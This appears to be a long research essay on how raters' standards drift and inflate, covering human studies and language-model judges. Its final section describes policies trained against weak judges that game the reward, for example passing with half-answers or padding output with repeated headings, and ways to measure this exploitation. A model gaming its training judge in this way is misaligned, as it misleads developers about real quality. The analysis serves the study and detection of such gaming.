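Suppose half the freelancers are good, and that good ones succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 20%. If every employer is honest, a good rating brings a wage of 0.68 and a bad one 0.32, a difference of 0.36. If almost every employer lies, nearly everyone has a good rating, so a good rating is no evidence of quality and brings only 0.50. The rare bad rating still brings 0.32, so the difference shrinks to 0.18.

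In this model, the penalty for a bad rating gets smaller as inflation spreads, which slows inflation down. With b at 0.1, an employer who feels 40% of the freelancer's loss would lie if everyone else were honest, because 0.4 × 0.36 is more than 0.1. The same employer would tell the truth if everyone else lied, because 0.4 × 0.18 is less than 0.1. The spiral needs a scale with more than two ratings, so that a middling rating can come to count as a bad one. Filippas and colleagues explore other assumptions in an appendix, but their main equations explain why ratings end up inflated, not why each inflated rating should produce another.

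A change in March 2015 made it possible to test whether consequences affect scores. The platform announced that the confidential scores would feed into a new public score on each freelancer's profile. It updated the public score only after five new ratings, so freelancers could not normally tell who had given which rating. An employer who feared only retaliation therefore had little reason to score differently. Yet the confidential scores began to rise immediately, while the scores predicted from the written reviews hardly moved.

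The effect was modest. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred analysis, the gap between actual and predicted scores widened by 0.067 points immediately and by another 0.011 each month, or about 0.2 points after a year on a scale that ends at 10. They conclude that employers became more generous mostly to avoid hurting freelancers' prospects, but allow that freelancers may instead have told employers the scores now counted and pressed for better ones.

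Wine ratings make the explanation look less complete, because they rose even though a wine can't respond to its rating and a single review does a winery little damage. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) applied a similar method to about 5.4 million English-language reviews from Vivino, an online wine marketplace. The average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the text stayed flat. Reviewers with many followers also inflated their ratings, although they had a reputation for accuracy to protect.

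Filippas and colleagues expected less inflation in ratings of products than in ratings of people, and wine ratings did rise much less. But reluctance to harm somebody can hardly explain even this smaller rise. Reviewers may instead copy the ratings they see around them, or the text method may show some inflation where there is none. The mix of wines may also have changed, because the data include at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, so the oldest reviews are mainly of wines that few people had rated.

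### Lenient on average or at the pass mark

Harvard's instructors and the platform's employers inflated marks at the top of the scale. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) examined records of high-school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and in Maryland from 2013 to 2023, and found that lowering the boundary at the bottom has different effects.

Denning and colleagues predicted each student's grade in maths or English from the student's score on a standardised test in the same subject, together with earlier grades, earlier test scores, absences and other characteristics. They counted teachers as lenient on average when their students regularly got higher grades than predicted. To measure leniency at the pass mark, they repeated the calculation using whether the student passed instead of the grade. They estimated each teacher's leniency in a given year from that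 teacher's other years, so that one unusually good class would not make its teacher look lenient.

When students' grades are higher than their test scores would predict, their teacher may be lenient, or may be good at something the test misses, such as teaching students to work in groups. Denning and colleagues reply that such skills should help students the following year, but students of teachers who were lenient on average went on to do worse.

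In theory, leniency at the pass mark can affect students differently from other lenient grading, which is a reason to measure the two separately. A high standard gives students a reason to study, but it can also make those who keep falling short give up. A student who fails a required course has to repeat it or leave without a diploma, so leniency at the pass mark can keep that student in school. It does little for a student who was going to pass anyway. In Los Angeles, teachers who were lenient in one way were usually lenient in the other (correlation 0.86). In Maryland the correlation was only 0.35, partly because 97% to 98% of students passed, which left little variation at the pass mark.

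The estimates below are for students whose maths and English teachers were, taken together, one standard deviation more lenient than average.

| Outcome | Lenient on average | Lenient at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's test scores | 0.02 standard deviations lower | No effect |
| High-school graduation | 0.8 percentage points lower in Los Angeles, 0.1 in Maryland | 0.2 to 0.5 points higher |
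| College | Lower enrolment | More enrolment in two-year degrees, less in four-year degrees |
| Work | Lower employment and earnings | Possibly a small early gain |

The effects on each student are small, but Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher whose average leniency is one standard deviation higher reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching. They observed earnings only up to six years after high school. Leniency at the pass mark mainly benefited students who had entered high school with low grades, but it also reduced graduation from four-year colleges.

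These results compare teachers with each other, so they don't show whether any teacher's standards slipped or whether raters grow more lenient with practice. Denning and colleagues argue that grades also inflated over time, but their evidence is weaker. The average grade in Los Angeles rose from 2.25 to 2.45 on a four-point scale, and it rose by 0.23 for students with average test scores. However, they standardised the scores within each year, so an average student in 2013 may have known more than an average student in 2004. The district's graduation rate rose from below 50% to 70% over roughly the same period, which could reflect better schooling, easier passing standards or both.

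### Which pressures reach people who rate AI

None of these studies involved people who rate AI outputs. How far their findings apply to scored oversight depends on whether raters there face similar consequences for giving low marks.

Contractors who mark a chatbot's answers should feel little reluctance to give low marks, because the chatbot has no income to lose. That reluctance could return if contractors check one another's work, because marking down a colleague's labels may reduce the colleague's pay. The reviewer is then in much the same position as an employer on the freelance platform.

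Raters are more likely to inflate marks to save effort. Harvard's instructors found that low grades took more work to defend, and an annotation form can create the same imbalance. If a 2 requires a written reason but a 5 doesn't, a rater paid by the task will earn more by giving 5s. Requiring a reason for every mark, or for a random sample of marks, would remove the difference.

Pressure to agree with other raters could produce the spiral that the two-rating model lacks. Suppose a firm keeps the raters who agree most often with their colleagues, and 60% of raters give a borderline answer a 5 while 40% give it a 4. An unsure rater does best by always choosing 5. As more raters do this, the 4s disappear and giving one becomes even riskier. The same pressure would push marks down if most raters had started at 4, so rewarding agreement strengthens whatever tendency the group already has. Rewarding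 agreement with specialists' marks on known answers avoids this, provided the specialists are not under the same pressure.

Comparing raters won't reveal a pressure that affects them all equally. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could identify the lenient and severe raters among OpenAI's fifteen because those raters differed from one another. If all fifteen had lowered their standards by the same amount, the differences would have stayed the same.

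Annotation firms compete for contracts much as Harvard's instructors compete for students, but the firms' clients don't always want high marks. A developer who buys marks to train a model has good reason to want strict, accurate ones, since lenient marks waste the training. But one who plans to publish the marks, or needs them to approve a release, may prefer a generous firm. The risk of inflation therefore depends on how the client uses the marks, which a firm can usually guess. Harvard's experience with student evaluations suggests that raters who believe a client dislikes low marks may avoid giving them, even if they are wrong and the client has never complained.

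Developers who grade their own models suffer most directly from a low mark, because it can delay their product. They also choose the judge, the rubric and the pass mark, so they can raise scores without persuading any rater to be more lenient. Online platforms have the same control over their rating scales. *Consequences of Rating Inflation* describes an experiment in which a food-delivery platform inflated restaurants' ratings in one region and left them unchanged elsewhere.

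This can happen even to an honest developer. Suppose a team has promised to release its model if at least 50% of the model's answers pass, and it tries three judges that pass 45%, 52% and 58% of them. The team is likely to examine the first judge's mistakes more closely than the third's, and may drop the first judge for sound reasons. The third judge makes mistakes too, but nobody had a reason to look for them. Judges in Sunkavalli's audit differed widely in severity, so the choice matters a great deal. The team could remove the temptation by testing the judges on separate answers that already have trusted marks, and choosing one before anyone sees how the new model scores.

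### Judges with nothing at stake

A frozen model judge faces no consequences for giving a low mark, since it has no contract to lose or colleagues to offend. A language-model judge might give different marks if its prompt described the consequences of a low score, but the difference would come from changed instructions rather than from a standard slipping under pressure.

Human raters can still pass their leniency on to an AI judge. A judge trained on inflated star ratings will be lenient from the start, though it won't become more so while its parameters stay frozen. If the developer retrains it every few months on fresh ratings from the same raters, their inflation will reach the judge in steps. Comparisons offer some protection, because a rater who has to pick the better of two answers can't give both the top mark. But pressure that favours one kind of answer, such as polite-sounding ones,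 will affect comparisons too.

Lenient grading's effect on students applies less directly to AI training. Students may study less when an A is easy to get, but a policy doesn't save effort for other things. Leniency harms its training only once the scores bunch together.

The pass mark has a closer parallel in GRPO training. Suppose a judge only passes or fails answers, and GRPO compares them in groups of eight. If 2% of answers pass, all eight fail in 85% of groups, and the policy learns almost nothing from those groups. If a more lenient pass mark lets 20% through, only 17% of groups have eight identical marks. Leniency has the opposite effect on a strong policy, because raising its pass rate from 80% to 98% increases the share of groups with identical marks from 17% to 85%.

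A low pass mark can thus help a weak policy keep learning, much as it kept weak students in school, but it can hold back a strong one. Because the weak policy is learning to write answers that only just pass, the company would have to raise the mark later. It would also need a separate, stricter pass mark for deciding on a release, because passing a mark set low to help training is weak evidence that the answers are good enough for patients.

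### When the work really is better

Rising marks are more likely to be deserved in AI training than at Harvard, because training is meant to improve the policy and can do so a great deal in weeks. Even on the freelance platform, where the evidence of inflation is strong, about a third of the rise in stars came with more positive reviews.

When the raters are human, a company could adapt Filippas and colleagues' method to tell a deserved rise in marks from an inflated one. The company in the medicines example could ask its raters for the official mark and, for a sample of answers, also ask them confidentially whether they would be happy for a relative to receive the answer. If official 5s double and the confidential opinions improve to match, the raters probably think the answers are better. If the confidential opinions don't change, the official marks have inflated.

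The second opinion has to remain without consequences. This is hard because the better it works, the more the company will want to use it to approve models or assess raters. The freelance platform's confidential scores began to inflate as soon as they had consequences. The company could limit the second opinions to checking the official marks and withhold them from anyone whose pay or product depends on the result.

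The comparison can detect leniency only when raters know they are marking an answer too high. Suppose the policy learns to sound more certain about side effects than the evidence allows, and raters sincerely find the new answers more helpful. Their official marks, confidential opinions and written comments would all improve, and anyone using the method would conclude that the work had got better.

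## How the work a rater has already seen shifts the standard

A rater's standard can move even when the marks have no consequences, because people and language models both judge work partly by comparing it with what they saw earlier. Training changes the work they compare against. In the medicines example, half of the answers might fail in the first week and only 6% in the last. Some research predicts that the judge will be stricter by the last week, and some predicts that it will be more lenient.

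### When bad examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, each for half a second, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, about half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there for the last 650. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

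The same thing happened with faces and with research proposals. Once threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral ones as threats. Participants acting as ethics reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare. Reviewing proposals is the closest of these tasks to marking AI outputs, because the reviewer reads a text and applies a standard to it.

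The researchers told one group in advance that blue dots would become less common, asked a second group to answer consistently, and gave a third group the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus for the five most consistent people. The category of blue still widened in all three groups. The bonus may have helped a little, since the statistical term that captures the shift was about 30% smaller for that group than for people with no instruction. With the instruction alone, it was larger. When the researchers instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, people called fewer dots blue.

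These were small samples of Harvard students (21 in the original dot experiment), and none of the students marked for weeks as a contractor would.

Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) describes one explanation, range–frequency theory. It holds that people judge an item by both its position between the worst and best items they have seen and its rank among them. Suppose the two count equally and answers range in quality from 0 to 100. In the first week the answers are spread evenly, so an answer at 50 is halfway up the range and better than half the others, which gives it a rating of 0.5. In the last week the same answer is still halfway up the range, but only 6% of the answers are worse, so its rating falls to (0.5 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.28.

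The theory also suggests that adding more extreme examples of the rare category could reduce the effect. Albrecht and Spektor cite later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when such examples were included. In the calculation above, adding a few very bad answers at −100 would put the same answer three-quarters of the way up the range and raise its value from 0.28 to about 0.4.

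### Feedback reverses the effect

Research on airport screening and radiology had long found the opposite: people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback could explain the conflict. They recruited 60 people online and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people widened their category of blue, as in the earlier experiments. When the program told them after each dot whether they had been right, they narrowed it.

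Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can track only their own answers, so when they notice that they keep saying "no", they compensate by saying "yes" more often. People with feedback can also track their errors, and when targets are rare, most errors are false alarms. Suppose a rater misjudges one in ten good answers and one in ten bad ones. If 50 of 100 answers are bad, the rater will learn from feedback that they passed five bad answers and failed five good ones. If only 10 are bad, they will learn that they passed one bad answer and failed nine good ones, and they will start to fail fewer answers.

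In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, people who had started with feedback kept the narrower standard after the feedback stopped.

It is less certain how far the widening extends beyond simple classification. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target among other items. People were much less ready to report a target when targets were rare, and feedback after every trial enlarged the shift. Smaller studies found larger shifts, perhaps because journals published striking results more readily. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the narrowing but produced no reliable widening. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block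 of trials influences the next*, the widening without feedback was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Marking an AI system's answers can involve both kinds of task. Deciding whether an explanation is clear enough is like classifying dots, while finding one wrong dose in a long answer is like searching a suitcase. A rater might therefore become stricter about clarity while missing more wrong doses, though none of these studies tested the two together.

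### Marks that rise with practice

Marks can rise even if the mix of work stays the same. O'Connor and Cheema report in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* that evaluations become more positive as the same person makes more of them. In their most convincing experiment, students rated ten short stories, one a day, over two weeks. The order was random, so the later stories were no better on average, but they got higher ratings. The students also found rating easier and quicker as they went on. O'Connor and Cheema argue that people mistake this ease for a quality of the work.

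The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* adds that the students rating short stories did not believe their ratings had become more favourable. It also reports rising ratings outside the laboratory. Three judges on a television dance contest gave higher scores season by season, in a record of 5,511 scores over 20 seasons. At a large American university, the average grade in a course rose from a B+ to an A- over about 20 successive offerings by the same instructor. O'Connor and Cheema tried to rule out better dancing, better teaching and general grade inflation as explanations, but their controls may have missed some real improvement. University instructors also have reasons to grade generously, whereas the students had little to gain from it.

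A company that keeps the same contractors for months should therefore expect their marks to drift upward somewhat. If it replaces them all at once, marks may fall because the newcomers are more critical, and the policy may seem to have got worse. O'Connor suggests giving raters an explicit standard as a possible but untested remedy.

### Criteria that change during marking

Raters may also change what they are looking for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products on language models as they used a tool for setting up automatic checks. The tool proposed criteria, collected the users' grades of outputs as good or bad, and picked the checks that best matched those grades. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading gave them new ideas about the criteria. Some went back and changed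 earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before seeing outputs. Their study of nine people working on one task is too small and narrow to prove a claim that general, but it does show that experienced users may change a standard within a single session, with no pressure to raise or lower the marks. In the terms of Bedeian and colleagues, this is gamma change, because the meaning of "good" changes. The standard can move in either direction. A rater who notices a new kind of error becomes stricter about it, while one who decides that a clumsy opening is harmless becomes more lenient.

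### Model judges that mark many items in one conversation

A frozen language-model judge doesn't learn from marking, so earlier work can affect its verdict only through the prompt. The prompt often includes earlier work because running many items through one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one for each. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect on yes/no verdicts about code, forum comments and meals. Across 84,088 calls, twelve models judged each item alone and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

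The history changed the usual verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, although chance must account for some of these changes. Borderline items were affected most. Verdicts shifted by an average of 13.5 percentage points on items where the judge's verdicts had varied most in fresh conversations, and by 4.1 points on items where it had always given the same verdict. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. In a smaller test on two models, a history of factual questions had much less effect than a history of verdicts.

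Temkit concludes that verdicts follow the history, so that a run of "no" makes another "no" more likely. The numbers don't clearly support this. Temkit's formula measures the change in the chance of "no" after a mostly-"no" or even history, and the change in the chance of "yes" after a mostly-"yes" one. The results for mostly-"no" and even histories are negative, which by the formula means fewer "no" verdicts, but Temkit describes them as more. The formula and Temkit's description imply these changes in the chance of a "yes", in percentage points, compared with a fresh conversation.

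| Earlier verdicts | As Temkit describes the result | As the formula defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −11.3 | +11.3 |
| Evenly split | −10.1 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 | +5.3 |

One of Temkit's follow-up tests fits the formula better. When GPT-4.1 Nano reviewed code in a fresh conversation, the probability that its answer opened with "Yes" was 0.13, and the probability rose after both kinds of one-sided history. The test is inconclusive because an answer can approve or reject code without opening with "Yes" or "No".

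The difference matters because as a policy improves, an evenly split history becomes mostly "yes". That change would make another "yes" about 15 points more likely according to Temkit's description, but about 5 points less likely according to the formula.

Other experiments point towards contrast, in which a good item makes the next one look worse. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three models each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, and the other two models behaved similarly. Some of that gap arises without contrast, because once a judge has rejected one of the 30 proposals, the remaining 29 are slightly better on average. This can produce a gap of up to 3.4 points. The measured gap was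 6.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 to 8.9, so contrast probably explains part of it.

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found a contrast effect in older models that graded search results in batches. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a mid-sized Llama 2 model scored documents lower when earlier documents in the batch had been highly relevant. But the direction of the effect may depend on the judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, seeing context from an agent's peers led some judges to rate an identical answer higher and others to rate it lower.

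### Earlier scores in the prompt

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people guessed that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models for a similar effect. The models marked 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the lowest acceptable mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the answer.

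Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the prompt contained these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's marks fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. The smallest of the three Llama models gave marks 0.25 points lower, while the marks from the two larger ones hardly changed.

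The experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, since both were added to the prompt together. In a closer look at GPT-4.1, an earlier score of 1.0 or 3.9 led to almost the same new score on one piece of creative writing. On one summary, however, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues never tried an earlier score of 4 or more, so their results don't show whether a good score raises the next one.

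In the same study, GPT-4.1 rechecked compliance-system messages that a smaller model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when the prompt left out the wrong label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. Telling the model to disregard earlier evaluations seemed to protect accuracy in a related test on the same system, but it didn't reduce their effect on numerical marks. Asking for step-by-step analysis made that effect larger.

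This form of anchoring can raise the pass rate even if the judge and the quality of the answers stay the same. Suppose a borderline answer has a 50% chance of passing when the judge sees no earlier score and a 36% chance when it sees a failing one, in line with GPT-4.1's average drop. If half the borderline answers in the first week are revisions shown with a failing score, 43% of borderline answers pass. As the policy improves, fewer drafts fail and come back for revision. If only a tenth of the borderline answers in the last week are shown with a failing score, about 49% pass, though they are no better than those in the first week.

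### A judge that keeps learning

When developers keep training the judge on recent marks, the judge can also learn from the changing mix of work. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small LSTM, a type of neural network that processes items in order and keeps a short memory of them. It had to sort numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high. The first 500 numbers were split evenly between the two categories, but nine-tenths of the next 500 were low.

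When high numbers were rare in the test as well, the network correctly classified nearly all the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones. It favoured the common category, whereas people in the original dot experiments had widened the rare one. Albrecht and Spektor point out that many standard learning models also favour the common category, because doing so reduces the total number of errors.

They conclude that simple learning from a sequence can't explain the human effect. But the network learned from correct labels, so it may be more comparable to the people who received feedback, who also under-reported the rare category. The network was tiny, and its results were similar whichever mix of numbers it trained on, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a large reward model would respond to retraining.

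### One borderline answer in the first week and the last

None of these studies followed a judge through the training of an AI system, so the predictions below are inferences from them. Suppose an answer about a blood thinner covers the main risks but doesn't explain what to do after a missed dose. The company asks for a mark on this same answer twice, in the first week, when half the other answers fail, and in the last week, when 6% do.

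| What affects the judge | Where it applies | The same answer in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers have become rare, no feedback | People | More likely to fail |
| Bad answers have become rare, feedback on each one | People | More likely to pass |
| The omission is hard to spot and such errors are now rare | People | More likely to pass, because the rater misses it |
| Months of practice | People | Likely to get a higher mark |
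| A changed criterion | People | Depends on the new criterion |
| Mostly "yes" verdicts earlier in the conversation | Model judge with a shared context | More likely to pass on Temkit's description, less likely by the formula |
| Contrast with the preceding answers | Model judge with a shared context | More likely to fail |
| A failing earlier score in the prompt | Model judge that receives old scores | More likely to pass if the score was there in the first week and is gone by the last |
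| Retraining on recent marks, mostly passes | Judge that developers keep training | More likely to pass |

Several of these effects can act on one rater at the same time. A contractor who has worked for three months without feedback may be quicker to see the omission as serious, because there is now little else to criticise, but also more generous from long practice. If the two effects cancel out, the answer gets the same mark in both weeks, and the company may think its raters are immune to both. The effects would then stop cancelling out when the company hired new raters or introduced feedback.

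It isn't clear from the studies which effect would be larger, because they measured different things in different units. The company could test this on its own raters by keeping some experienced ones on the first week's mix of good and bad answers. Any rise in those raters' marks for equally good work would come from practice, not from a change in the mix.

### Presenting the work to the judge

The simplest way to protect a model judge is to give it a fresh context for each item, with no earlier answers, verdicts or scores in the prompt. This removes both the accumulated verdicts and the contrast with earlier answers, so the company doesn't need to know which has the stronger effect. It costs more because the provider can't reuse the processing of a shared conversation. Temkit suggests that a company short of money should reserve fresh contexts for the items on which the judge is least certain.

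Temkit also advises anyone who has to mark in batches to interleave likely passes and likely fails. The experiment behind this advice is unconvincing. When Temkit sorted the items from good to bad, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100%, but an accurate judge would produce much the same pattern. Compared with verdicts from fresh conversations, there was a reliable overall shift when the items were interleaved but not when they were sorted.

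Shuffling still helps when comparing two versions of a policy. If raters mark first-week and last-week answers in one mixed batch, without knowing which are which, they apply the same standard to both on average. Marks still rise with practice when the order is random, as the short-story experiment showed, but shuffling spreads the rise evenly over both sets.

Raters can't judge each answer in isolation, but the company can control what else they see. It can add answers known to be bad, to keep the share of failures steady. This costs more as the policy improves, because raters have to grade more added answers. If 6% of new answers are bad, the company has to add 88 bad answers for every 100 new ones to bring the share of failures back to 50%, or 31 to bring it to 28%. Some of the added answers should only just fail, so that raters can't recognise them at a glance, and the company has to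 leave all of them out of the policy's scores and training data. A steady mix helps preserve the first-week standard but doesn't correct it if it was wrong.

If the company gives its raters feedback on every answer when few are bad, most of the corrections will be for being too strict, and the raters may start to let bad answers through. It could instead give feedback on a separate set with equal numbers of good and bad answers, where both kinds of mistake come up. Caruso and colleagues describe a related method from research on visual search, in which short blocks with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report targets. The effect carried over into later blocks with few targets and no feedback.

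The company can also put some first-week answers back into the queue and compare each rater's old and new marks. The repeats should be ordinary answers, because raters may remember unusual ones. The comparison gives an early warning of a shifting standard, and a fixed set of answers with trusted labels allows a fuller statistical check.

### Drift or a better standard?

A rater may have good reason to mark an old answer differently. Levari and colleagues point out that some concepts ought to depend on what else is available. A shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The company may want the standard for "the best answer we have" to rise as the policy improves. But "safe to send to a patient" should mean the same in the last week as in the first, unless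 someone learns something new about safety.

Suppose raters notice that more and more answers tell patients to ask a pharmacist without answering the question. The rubric's writers didn't think to forbid this because the early policy seldom did it. Adding a criterion against it would be a justified refinement. But if a rater starts failing answers over commas because there is nothing worse to find, the standard has drifted.

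A practical test is whether the rater can write the new reason down and would apply it to the first-week answers too. The company can then have someone, preferably a person who hasn't spent months in the same queue, re-mark a sample of those answers under the new wording without knowing which week they came from. If 20% of the sample earned a 5 under the old wording and 12% does under the new one, the company should compare the last week's share of 5s with 12%.

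## Training against a fixed judge and telling better work from gamed scores

A frozen model judge that scores each answer in a fresh context avoids the boundary shifts that affect human raters. But the quality an answer needs for a given score can still fall, because training moves the policy towards the kinds of answer that the judge overrates.

### A judge that accepts half an answer

Suppose the rubric for a question about a blood thinner includes the item "names the warning signs of serious bleeding and says what to do after a missed dose". An answer meets the item only if it does both. The judge passes every answer that does both, none that do neither, and 60% of those that do only one. These rates stay the same throughout training, but the share of each kind of answer changes.

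| Out of 100 answers | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 20 | 25 |
| One part | 20 | 70 |
| Neither part | 60 | 5 |
| Passes | 32 | 67 |
| Passes with a part missing | 12 | 42 |

The pass rate more than doubles, while the share of complete answers rises only from 20% to 25%. The share of passes that are undeserved rises from 38% in the first week to 63% in the last. A company that checked the judge at the start would have found that it passed 12 of the 80 inadequate answers, or 15%. By the end it passes 42 of 75, or 56%, although it treats each kind of answer exactly as before.

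A single grading mistake can make GRPO reinforce an answer it should discourage. For example, a group of four answers to a two-part question might include one complete answer, one that covers only one part, and two that cover neither. A correct judge passes only the complete answer, which gets a relative score of +1.73 while the others get −0.58, so training makes the half-answer less likely. If the judge wrongly passes the half-answer too, both passing answers get +1, and training makes the half-answer more likely.

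In this example complete answers still pass more often than half-answers, so longer training might eventually teach the policy the second part. If the judge passed every half-answer, the policy would get no extra reward for including the second part. Consistent errors therefore do more harm than scattered ones, and an average error rate doesn't distinguish them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows this with judges that accept wrong answers close to the right one. When the accepted errors were all on one side of the right answer, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to err in that direction. By the end, the judge was accepting nearly all the policy's wrong answers.

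### Scoring the same answers twice

A developer can look for gamed scores by having two judges score each output. The judge used in training gives the proxy score, and a more trusted judge, whose scores are never used in training, gives the reference score.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one that stood in for human judgement, and then trained policies against the small ones. The scores the small models gave the policies kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose and then fell.

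*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much training against a fixed reward model can improve quality. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and let K be the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point, which measures how far it has moved. The maximum gain in quality grows roughly as √min(K, log M), so once K passes log M, moving the policy further brings no additional gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the maximum gain by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement. Because it gives only the maximum gain, it explains why quality stops improving but not why it then falls.

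The same divergence appears with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested it on 1,000 hard health questions that were not in the training data and had rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, gave the reference score. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions the reference score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

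Newer inexpensive judges have the same problem as GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024 and is weak by current standards. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained the same Qwen model on health questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell.

### Could the reference judge be wrong?

Yang and colleagues argue that a constant difference in taste between the two judges can't explain why their curves move in opposite directions. If the reference score is true quality plus a constant bias, any change in the score equals the change in quality. A consistently harsh judge might put the whole curve ten points too low, but it couldn't make a rising curve fall. The researchers therefore interpret only the opposite directions of the curves, not the size of the gap between the scores.

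The argument fails if b depends on the answers, because the answers change during training. If the reference judge gives long answers lower scores and the policy starts writing longer ones, the reference score could fall while quality stays the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer other evidence. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer in the science run continued until it hit the length limit. Given answers like these, the judge's bias against length is unlikely to be the only reason for a lower reference score.

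The reference judge can also score gamed work too highly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy as small as Llama-3.1-8B, trained against judges that reason before scoring, learned patterns that also misled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A falling reference score is good evidence of gaming, but rising scores from both the training judge and the reference judge don't rule it out, because the same trick may have misled both.

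A reference judge should have different weaknesses from the training judge. Lambert describes how Anthropic once split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, using one to train the policy and the other to check it. This exposes mistakes specific to one half of the data, but both models would learn any preference the raters shared, such as one for confident answers.

### The exploitation rate

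Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to measure how much of a policy's apparent progress came from the training judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

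As in the rubric scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, the training reward was the weight an answer earned divided by the total weight:

R = (Σ₊ w g + Σ₋ |w| (1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Undesirable features have negative weights, and the second sum gives credit for avoiding them. Every weight in these datasets was positive, so the second sum was empty.

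At each checkpoint, 25 training steps apart, the researchers looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

N is 1 for a new credit, and J is 1 when the panel unanimously rejects it. In the blood-thinner example, if all 32 answers that passed in the first week still pass and the panel is always right, the 35 new passes are 5 complete answers and 30 half-answers. The exploitation rate is therefore 30/35, or 86%.

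| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The results with GPT-4o-mini don't seem to depend on the policy's size. When the researchers repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

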